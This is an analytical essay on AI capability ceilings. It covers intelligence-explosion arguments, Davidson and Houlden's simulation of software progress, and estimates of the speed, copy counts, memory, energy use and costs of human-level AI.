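François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, doubts that a better brain would achieve much by itself. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", an essay MIRI quotes at length, he argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He says a clever child who grew up 10,000 years ago never learned to read and achieved little by modern standards. He also says people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve proportionally harder problems than everyone else. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he again argued that the brain isn't what limits very intelligent people's achievements. On this view, an AI with a superhuman brain would accomplish about as much as its surroundings allowed.

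In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet also argues that science as a whole progresses linearly, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on the last. Physics, for instance, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. He concludes that a self-improving AI would stagnate "soon enough, rather than explode".

Yudkowsky broadly accepts the description of recent science but blames human institutions and the limits of human brains. He rejects the comparison between geniuses and ordinary people, because all human brains have nearly the same design. The mathematician John von Neumann didn't have a brain 100 times as large as other people's, or one 10,000 times as fast.

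Genetics also makes it unlikely that geniuses have mental machinery that others lack. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection has little chance to favour such a rare combination, so complex abilities spread only when nearly everyone has the parts. The difference between von Neumann and an average person is therefore a poor guide to what a very different kind of mind could do.

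Yudkowsky's evidence that one mind can beat a civilization is weaker. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four strong players. This shows that human minds don't combine very efficiently. But it was only one game, and choosing a chess move suits a single mind much better than building a chip factory does. Yudkowsky also sees no sharp line between Go and the problems people solve in general, though he admits someone might find one. One plausible dividing line is whether a problem has answers that can be checked.

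Chollet's argument about tools and experiments is stronger. An AI can't learn how a new drug affects patients without a laboratory or a hospital. But unlike a child who grew up outside civilization, today's models have learned from much of what people have written, and companies give them software tools and access to other AI agents. If their surroundings limit them, that limit will rise as laboratories and tools improve, and AI can help improve both. Dependence on surroundings is a good reason to expect slower progress, but not to expect progress to stop at the level of the best human expert.

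### Why evolution stopped where it did

Some biological limits on human intelligence don't apply to computers, so the lack of a more intelligent animal doesn't mean that AI progress would stop near the top of the human range. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. An adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, which was a serious burden for ancestors who often went hungry. A data centre also needs a great deal of power, but it can be as large as a company can afford to build.

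Evolution also can't reach every good design. Yudkowsky points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because a series of small changes, each useful in itself, doesn't easily lead to them. Engineers don't have to work that way. He also infers from the growth of human brains over the last few million years that each increase in size brought larger benefits than before, presumably because the brain's "software" was also improving. If that is right, human evolution hadn't reached diminishing returns to intelligence when it arrived at the present level.

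The inference is uncertain, since brains might have grown for other reasons, such as competition for mates. The rest of the argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that minds more intelligent than people are very probably possible. AI developers may still not know how to build them, and training on human text and human judgments may not produce them.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

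Machines have already passed through the human range at several tasks. According to AI Impacts, this took 49 years in chess, more than 30 in Go and three in image classification.

The times differ partly because the ranges are different. The chess range ends with the strongest player on record, while the image range ends with a person who has practised a sorting task. Starting conditions also affected the times. Chess programs first ran on the computers of the 1950s and improved as hardware did, gaining about 2,100 rating points at an average of 42 a year. Researchers who worked on image classification in the 2010s already had fast chips and huge collections of labelled pictures.

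In Go, the method mattered most. A player has about 250 possible moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so programs that searched through moves played badly. Progress was slow until researchers combined search with neural networks, which made possible the final six-month jump to champion level. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have predicted that jump years too late. Progress in a field where AI is improving slowly today could also speed up suddenly if someone finds a better method.

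Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best human players. By 2020 the top chess program had a rating 676 points above the highest that any person has achieved, which corresponds to odds of about 49 to 1 in its favour. Early versions of AlphaGo learned from human games and still surpassed the people who played them.

These cases are limited evidence because researchers chose them for being easy to score, and a program can learn chess or Go by playing against itself. Image classifiers, however, are scored against labels written by people, so one that saw more accurately than the labellers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. Its score could flatten near the human level even if its ability kept rising. Tests of medical diagnosis or essay writing can have the same problem, so an apparent plateau in AI may come from the test.

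### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than a board game because it has no fixed set of moves, and nobody knows the answers to its open problems. Proofs are still unusually easy to check, because a mathematician can write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made reportable progress on roughly 9% of them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took, on average, about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

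This is good evidence that imitation doesn't limit AI to repeating what people already know. It is weaker evidence that the model is better than the best mathematicians, because an unsolved problem may be very hard, or few people may have tried it. A fair comparison would require strong mathematicians to spend similar effort on the same 4,000 problems, which would take an enormous number of people.

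The Riemann hypothesis, a precise claim about how prime numbers are distributed, doesn't have this weakness. Many of the world's best mathematicians had tried to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found a proof, which Alpöge announced on November 20. By Alpöge's account, the search began in an easier setting, and Alpöge steered it towards one where two ideas might be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

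Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no paper explaining it. The next day two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that it is correct.

It is now very hard to argue that AI will plateau below the best mathematicians, at least at finding proofs. Alpöge and Claude together solved a problem that had been open for 167 years. It is less clear how much of that work was beyond human ability. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude might have had an idea that a top mathematician could have had, after trying far more possibilities than a person has time for. The results are consistent with superhuman insight, but also with expert-level insight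 combined with great speed and knowledge of every branch of mathematics.

They also don't solve the problem of unchecked fields. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that a theorem is interesting or that anyone understands why it is true. People had already posed the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI chose the problems for its model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Someone still has to work out which results matter and how they fit into the rest of mathematics.

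*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against ranking AI on a single scale of intelligence. It argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't show broad ability, and that failing at something obvious doesn't rule out outstanding intelligence. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still make an absurd mistake when advising on a merger, and that mistake would be no reason to doubt the proof.

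Much of AI research is also easy to check, so the mathematics results make an acceleration more plausible in the skills that improve algorithms than across all other abilities.

### Deriving general relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test closer to the unchecked part of science. According to *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

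Much of the raw material for general relativity was already available. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s. But nobody had a program that could check whether a theory of gravity was right. Einstein had to decide which facts mattered and which assumptions to give up. The test would measure whether an AI can do the same, and today's physicists can grade the result because they know the answer.

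The test would be difficult to run fairly. People have written far more since 1911 than before, so the model would have much less text to learn from than current models do, and a failure might only show that it had too little data. Later physics could also leak into the training data through the notes in modern editions of old books. The question itself could give too much away, for example by asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, which was Einstein's central idea.

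Passing the test would be strong evidence that AI can do original science at the top of the human range, including choosing what to assume. It wouldn't show that AI can go further, because a person did the same thing in a few years. To show that, an AI would have to find a theory that physicists are still missing, and experiments would have to confirm it.

### Where the possible ceilings lie

AI progress will eventually stop, and Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop it. The table starts with those that could take effect earliest. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence above.

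| Ceiling | What causes it | Could it lie near human level? |
|---|---|---|
| The starting system | Flaws in the first AI that its successors can't escape | Yes, or below it |
| Training data | Missing information, especially about context and skills that are hard to put into words | Yes, in fields that depend on such information |
| The type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may use computation far less well than some other design could | Possibly, but apparently not in mathematics |
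| The type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Unlikely |
| Available resources | One solar system has only so much matter and energy | No, far above it |
| Intelligence itself | Some things are impossible to predict or achieve, however good the reasoning | Far above it overall, but not for every task |

According to Ord, many discussions of an intelligence explosion assume this last ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a sufficiently unfair game. People are already at this limit on a few tasks. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI will ever be better at it. Because weather is chaotic, tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow until a detailed forecast several months ahead is practically impossible, for an AI as much as for a person. AI could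 therefore stay close to human performance at some kinds of prediction while far surpassing people in mathematics.

Resources and hardware are unlikely to stop AI at the human level, because the human brain is small and runs on about 20 watts. A company that can't make its chips more efficient can still buy more of them.

The starting system, the training data and the type of algorithm are the factors most likely to limit progress near the human range. All three depend on how people currently build AI. A company could replace a flawed starting system, pay experts to demonstrate skills that nobody has written down, or discover a better design than today's neural networks. The length of a plateau near human level would depend on how hard those changes were. Progress could resume within months if AI only needed data that companies could buy, but a new type of algorithm might take decades to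 find, particularly if AI had stalled before it could help much with the search.

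## How far an explosion could go before it flattens

An explosion that carried AI past the human range would still eventually flatten. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because progress will run into computational and physical limits, but it is uncertain how much progress is possible first. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a simulation to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They put the chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress at about 20%. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more chips in a typical recent year.

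### The simulation

The simulation starts when an AI company fully automates its research. As in Forethought's interviews, 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher. From then on the stock of chips is fixed, and the company never pauses for safety or legal checks.

"Software" includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and tools. It counts as doubling when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress. A year of recent progress therefore equals eight doublings, four from software and the equivalent of four from chips.

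The program repeats four steps:

1. Software doubles.
2. The clock moves forward by the time the doubling took.
3. The next doubling time is the last one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. r falls by a fixed amount, which is set so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Here p measures how much faster research goes when AI labour doubles but the number of chips doesn't. Davidson and Houlden get 0.3 by multiplying their estimates of λ (0.6) and labour's share of research (0.5). They also halve r to account for chips, so their median of 1.2 corresponds to 2.4 in the notation used so far. Doublings get shorter as long as their r is above 1.

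| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With every assumption at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days and the second takes 3% less. But r falls to 1 after about four and a half months, when software has covered only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Software is then improving about a third faster than at the start, and the pace slows from there. The first year brings about 4.4 years of progress, compared with 4 if r had stayed at 1. Most of the explosion in this case therefore comes from the initial jump in research speed, and very little comes from acceleration.

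### The initial speed-up and r

Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of the initial speed-up. The five researchers Forethought interviewed estimated, on average, a 5-fold speed-up for AI progress as a whole and 10-fold for software alone. Estimating each source of speed-up separately gave 28-fold for software. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. In that model, thinking 30 times as fast makes research 5.5 times as fast, while having 30 times as many researchers makes it only 2.8 times as fast.

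The median of 8 is deliberately lower than most of these, because less capable AI will already have made some of the easier discoveries, and may be making them now. If AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, part of the eightfold jump has already happened.

Davidson and Houlden again start from the computer vision estimate of r, which is 1.4. They double it for gains in capability and add 45% for improvements made after training, which brings it to about 4. They then reduce it to 3 to account for the fixed supply of experiment compute, to 1.7 for the fixed scale of hardware, and to 1.2 for the discoveries that researchers will have used up by 2030.

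Any of these adjustments could be wrong enough to change the answer. The doubling for capability relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

### How far away the ceiling is

No software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so there must be a limit to how far software can improve. To estimate how far away that limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations, and that each operation is as useful in the finished AI as in a human expert's brain. The AI would then need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job. They widen this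 estimate to between 100 and a million times.

Human learning isn't the limit either, so they add allowances for ways to improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant experience | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the design | 3 to 100 times |
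| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better way of learning | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first and largest allowance is for human brains being undertrained, meaning that they get too little data for their size. A person takes in roughly 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second, but has about 10^14 connections between brain cells. Developers of language models often aim for about 20 pieces of data per weight. If the same rule applied to brains, with each connection counted as a weight, a brain would need two million times as much data as a person takes in, and a smaller network with more data could reach the same ability with far less computation. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, but the shortness of human life is a plausible reason for them to be undertrained.

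The low figures multiply to about 10^4 and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought the high total was extreme and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10^10. Including the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated AI researcher. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

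Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by a factor of about 10^12. This estimate reuses the same allowances for improving on the brain, so it is not independent support.

Much of this is guesswork. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked why a fundamentally better way of learning should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this figure was "especially ungrounded" and that the range for the ceiling should probably be much wider. He had asked various people how large each gain might be and had others review their answers. Another reader noticed that the high figures multiplied to 10^14, not 10^12 as the paper had first stated. Davidson corrected the total but kept the limit of 10^10, so that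 limit depends more on his judgment than on the list of gains.

The historical record doesn't settle how far an explosion could go. Davidson and Houlden cite a 100-fold gain in training efficiency over three years and don't know of a much larger one, which makes a gain of 10^10 look doubtful. But the 100-fold figure measures the drop in computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The ceiling is a limit on how much more ability the same computation can produce, and nobody seems to have measured that over a long period.

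### What drives the results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They trust these figures to one digit at most. They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a radically new kind of AI.

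The first result can be checked by hand. If r stays at 1, software keeps improving at its initial pace. Software accounted for only half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. The initial speed-up therefore has to be more than 6, which has a 60% chance under the assumed range. In the simulation r changes, but it is only slightly more likely to start above 1 than below, so the answer stays close to 60%.

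Ten years of progress also requires that the ceiling be more than ten years of progress away (a 60% chance) and that r start above 1 (a 58% chance). The chance of both is about 35%. A reader who reran the simulation with r constant until software hit the ceiling got 33%. The gradual fall in r reduces this to 18%, because progress usually slows well before the ceiling.

That gradual fall is an assumption not based on measurements. Davidson thinks r could easily drop below 1 after a few tenfold improvements, even if software's limit is much further away. r could also stay high until software is close to that limit.

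The next table shows the years of progress in the first year when one assumption changes at a time and the others stay at their medians.

| Assumption changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| r at the start | 1.0 | 11 (the ceiling) |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The most influential assumption is the value of r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds an estimate for language models but leaves open whether r is above 1. The distance to the ceiling matters less at the median, because progress slows long before reaching it, but it matters much more if r is high. With r at 3.6, software reaches the ceiling in about eight months, and only a higher ceiling would allow more progress. When Davidson raised the allowance for improving on the brain from 10^10 to 10^16, the chance of ten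 years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the company had to retrain its models from scratch as progress sped up, which made almost no difference to the results. In another version, AI took over research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They also assumed a higher r and a more distant ceiling for that version because it starts earlier, and these changes probably explain the increase.

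The simulation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips at 1. If the true value is lower, a shortage of experiments would end the explosion sooner. But the simulation also leaves out the chips that real companies would keep buying, which would speed up the explosion.

### From 30,000 AIs to 30 million

To show what such progress could mean, Davidson and Houlden describe a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and 30 times as fast. Six years of progress turns them into 30 million, each 120 times as fast as a person and better than the top expert by about three times the gap between the top and median experts.

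The conversion comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, where Ryan Greenblatt guesses what a company could get from each tenfold increase in effective compute. Each increase could give it 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and ranked 20 times higher among human professionals, which is like going from 20th best to best. Six such increases give about 1,000 times as many copies, 4 times the speed and a 10^8-fold improvement in rank. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, a factor of 10^3 below the best, so 10^8 is nearly three such gaps.

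Rankings stop at the best living person, so this extends the scale beyond any human. Greenblatt prefers to count in standard deviations, which puts AI about six standard deviations above the best people after the same six increases. For comparison, the best person in a profession of 2 million is about five standard deviations above the median. He warns that the returns to extra ability could diminish sharply just beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of this within it.

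The example is also more dramatic than the median simulation, in which six years of progress takes a little over two years. The simulation starts with AIs as good as the company's average researcher rather than top experts.

### A ceiling just above human level

The simulation's lowest ceiling is six years of progress away, so it doesn't cover a plateau near the human range, but the same four steps work for a lower ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put the gap in rank between the first automated researchers and the best human expert at about 100-fold. By Greenblatt's rule, AI would close that gap in about 1.5 years of progress, so a ceiling two years of progress away would be slightly above the best human researcher.

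With the other assumptions at their medians, the company makes a year of progress in the first three months and matches the best human researcher in less than six months. After a year it has made 1.9 years of progress, and the last doubling takes another year. Doublings get shorter only for about the first month, and software never improves more than 7% faster than at the start. A larger initial speed-up or a higher r would make the plateau arrive sooner but could not raise it.

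Davidson and Houlden mention two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would produce more than one tenfold improvement. If the limit were that low, the explosion would end in less than four months, and AI would still be somewhat worse than the best human researcher.

A ceiling on software would not be enough to hold AI at human level, however. If chips supplied half of recent progress and companies kept adding them at the same rate, AI would keep improving at about half its recent pace. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could eventually increase effective compute about a millionfold, and that making more chips with the energy available on Earth could multiply it by another 100,000. AI would level off for good only if extra computation also stopped making it more capable. Ord also doesn't assume that all explosions end at the same level of intelligence,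 so one company's AI might pass the level where another's stopped.

By Greenblatt's rule, even the two-year ceiling would give the company about 270,000 AI researchers instead of 30,000, and each would think roughly 47 times as fast as a person.

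## Speed, copying, memory and energy in a human-level AI

If AI came to reason about as well as the best people but never better, what it could achieve would depend on how fast it works, how many copies can run, what they remember and how much they cost.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarized in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three ways of surpassing human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. An AI that never reasons better than the best people could still have the first two advantages.

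Speed is more flexible than copying. A mind 100 times as fast as a person can replace a team of 100 by doing their work one piece after another, and it can also speed up work whose steps must be done in order. If a proof has 50 steps, each of which takes a day of thought and depends on the one before, the fast mind needs about four working hours. A team of 100 ordinary minds still needs 50 days, although it could try 100 different proofs in that time.

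In principle, enough speed can replace quality, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation step by step. But an AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work.

Making many attempts is a more practical substitute for greater intelligence, as long as someone can recognize a success. If an expert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right idea on each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. More attempts don't help if the idea is beyond any expert.

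The attack on HAWK shows what AI agents can achieve by making many attempts. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with them was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management.

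The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the grid of points on which HAWK is based. Earlier research had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but had left open whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The discovery cut the work needed to break the smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break.

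Two agents examined the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, so a lone expert who made the first agent's mistake would have missed the attack. The contrast between 60 hours and two years is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody counted the human reviewers' hours. The result fits an AI that reasons about as well as a top cryptographer and can follow up many more ideas.

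### Speed

Language models read and write tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. According to Forkast, AA-AgentPerf sets speed targets from 20 to 180 tokens a second in its benchmark of how many coding agents a computer system can run at once. The table compares these targets with typical speeds for people.

| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 |
| Person speaking | 150 |
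| Person reading | 240 |
| Model writing 20 tokens a second | 900 |
| Model writing 180 tokens a second | 8,100 |

A model therefore writes about 6 to 54 times as fast as a person speaks. But it doesn't necessarily think that much faster, because it may write a lot of reasoning before it answers. At 20 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take 17 minutes, while an expert might make the same decision in ten seconds. The time each takes to finish a whole project is a better comparison.

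*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, into another programming language, Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000, with one engineer supervising 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The new program passed all of Bun's existing tests and had 19 known new faults, which the team has fixed. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, but this is a personal guess by an employee of Anthropic, which owns Bun. The new program is real, however, and Willison (2026) found signs of it inside an ordinary installation of Anthropic's coding tool.

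The copies read 5.9 billion tokens of new text. If all 64 ran the whole time, each averaged about 4,400 words a minute, 18 times as fast as a person reads.

Yet each copy worked more slowly than an engineer would have. Three engineers at 2,000 hours each would work 6,000 hours in total, while 64 copies running for 11 days worked about 16,900. On these figures, a copy took 2.8 hours to do what an engineer would do in one, partly because two copies reviewed each piece of code another had written. The project finished 33 times faster because so many copies worked at once and ran around the clock.

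Fast minds also have to wait for the rest of the world. For a mind 50 times as fast as a person, a five-minute test feels like about four hours. Some of Bun's tests took more than a minute, and a single slow search could freeze the computer's disk for several minutes.

### Copying

A trained model is a file of weights, which a company can load onto as many chips as it has. Each chip can also run many copies of the model at once. Reading the weights from memory to produce a token is slow, but the chip can use one reading to produce the next token for dozens of copies. Running more copies at once raises total output but slows each copy, so a company can choose to run fewer fast copies or more slow ones.

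*Counting AGIs* estimates the number of copies by dividing the available computing power by the amount that one copy needs. The same method gives a rough figure for Anthropic:

1. **Spending.** Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.
2. **Chips.** Assume that all of it pays for Nvidia GB300 chips at $5 an hour each, including power and buildings. That is about 910,000 chips.
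3. **Use.** Assume that half of them run agents and the rest do training and experiments. That leaves about 460,000.
4. **Copies per chip.** Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 in AA-AgentPerf, which uses the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most capable models need more hardware, so assume one to five copies per chip.

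The result is between 460,000 and 2.3 million copies of a top model running at once. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so these copies could work as many hours as 1.9 million to 9.6 million full-time employees.

The range of one to five copies comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run either about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro or enough copies of the best models to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. By these estimates, a copy of a top model takes 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

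These figures count hours of work and don't account for its quality. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that did might need more computation than today's models, so fewer copies could run. Customers also compete with researchers for chips, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

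### Memory

A model's weights store what it learned in training. Recent large models have trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. A person who read full-time for 60 years would get through less than 1/4,000 of that. But the models' recall is unreliable, and they sometimes invent details.

The second kind is the context window, the text a model can refer to while it works. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced a test of coding agents with contexts of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person would need about 52 hours to read that much and would remember little of the exact wording. A large project can still exceed a million tokens. At ten tokens a line, Bun's old code alone was about five million. The copies therefore worked on separate files and shared written notes, including a guide to translating common patterns.

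Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that digital minds can also share what they learn far better than people can. A person's knowledge is in the connections between brain cells, and no two brains have the same wiring, so nobody can copy one person's connections into another's brain. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it from those words. But copies of a model have identical weights. If 1,000 copies each study different material, a computer can average the weight changes each would make and apply the result to all of them, so every copy learns from all the material. Developers already train large models across thousands of chips this way.

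If copies could learn like this from their daily work, a million of them would together gain 500 working years of experience every hour. At present they mostly can't, because a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model starts each new task with the same abilities, plus whatever notes someone gives it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and found that they struggle to do so.

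This is a serious disadvantage in jobs where people become much more useful after a year. A company can retrain its model on records of past work, but that takes time, and the records may not show which decisions were good. Unless developers solve this, an AI could match the best experts on a new problem and still do worse than a less brilliant person who has worked on similar problems for years.

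### Does AI have an energy advantage?

Hinton regards digital AI's high energy use as a trade-off for being easy to copy. The same weights work on every chip only if the chips behave identically, and this takes far more power than the brain's looser methods. A brain uses about 20 watts, while a GB300 uses more than a thousand.

The comparison changes when many copies share a chip. The AA-AgentPerf results imply that each copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 11 to 16 watts, less than a brain. They also imply only about 940 watts per chip, which probably leaves out some of the servers and cooling. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* allows 550 to 1,300 watts of data-centre power for the equivalent of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. A GB300 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so two kilowatts per GB300 is a reasonable round figure. At that power, each copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 35 watts, and each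 copy of a top model, at one to five per chip, uses 400 to 2,000.

The Bun project is long enough to compare the energy people and machines use on a whole job. A human body uses about 100 watts, a fifth of it in the brain, so three engineers use about 2,630 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a year, including nights and weekends. The 64 copies ran for 11 days at 400 to 2,000 watts each and used roughly 6,800 to 34,000 kWh.

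The engineers and the model also used energy while learning to do the job. If each engineer took 25 years to raise and educate and works for 40, three years of work account for 1,640 kWh of the energy used in those 25 years. If training the model drew 100 megawatts for 100 days, and a million copies then run for six months before a better model replaces them, the Bun project's share of the training energy is about 930 kWh. Counting all the research computing raises that share to about 9,300 kWh if the final training run was only a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024.

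| Energy in kWh | Three engineers | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | 2,630 | 6,800 to 34,000 |
| Share of training | 1,640 | 930 to 9,300 |
| Total | 4,270 | 7,700 to 43,000 |

On these assumptions the machines used about 2 to 10 times as much energy as the engineers' bodies, or 9 to 50 times as much as their brains alone. It is debatable whether to count the energy used to grow and transport the engineers' food, which is several times what the food contains. Counting it could bring the engineers' energy use up to or above that of the machines.

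Whether an AI uses less energy than an engineer for the same work depends on how fast it works. An engineer's body uses about 440 watt-hours per hour worked, counting the energy it uses during time off. A copy of a top model uses 400 to 2,000 watt-hours per hour of running. Leaving training aside, the copy must do about one to five hours of an engineer's work in an hour to use less energy, depending on how much power it draws. On Bun, each copy did only about a third of an hour of an engineer's work per hour.

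A model can write short pieces much faster than a person and with less energy. If a person needs two hours to write a 1,000-word summary, they use about 880 watt-hours. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then the summary, at 20 tokens a second, takes nine and a half minutes and uses between 63 and 315 watt-hours.

Newer hardware also reduces the energy each agent needs. Wccftech reports that one megawatt supports about 61,400 agents on GB300 chips, compared with 2,600 on the older H200. The gain may be smaller for other models, since an H200 could run only 1.4 copies of the model in this comparison. But even with only a tenfold gain for top models, running the copies for the Bun project would take 680 to 3,400 kWh, which is about the same as or less than the engineers' bodies used.

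AI therefore has no general energy advantage over people today, though it has one on tasks it finishes quickly. Energy is also a small part of the cost of a single project. At ten cents per kWh, even 34,000 kWh costs $3,400, about 2% of Bun's bill. Energy matters more for how many copies can run in total, because a data centre can't run more chips than its power supply allows.

### Falling costs

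The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling much faster than hardware alone would explain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in science, mathematics and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

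If AI stops getting more capable, falling costs could still let a fixed budget run more copies each year. At 13-fold a year, money that pays for 1,000 copies today would pay for 169,000 in two years. But costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. After a plateau, each year would add to the time since a model first reached the top score, so the slower rate is the better guide. At that rate, the money for 1,000 copies would still pay for about 22,000 in two years.

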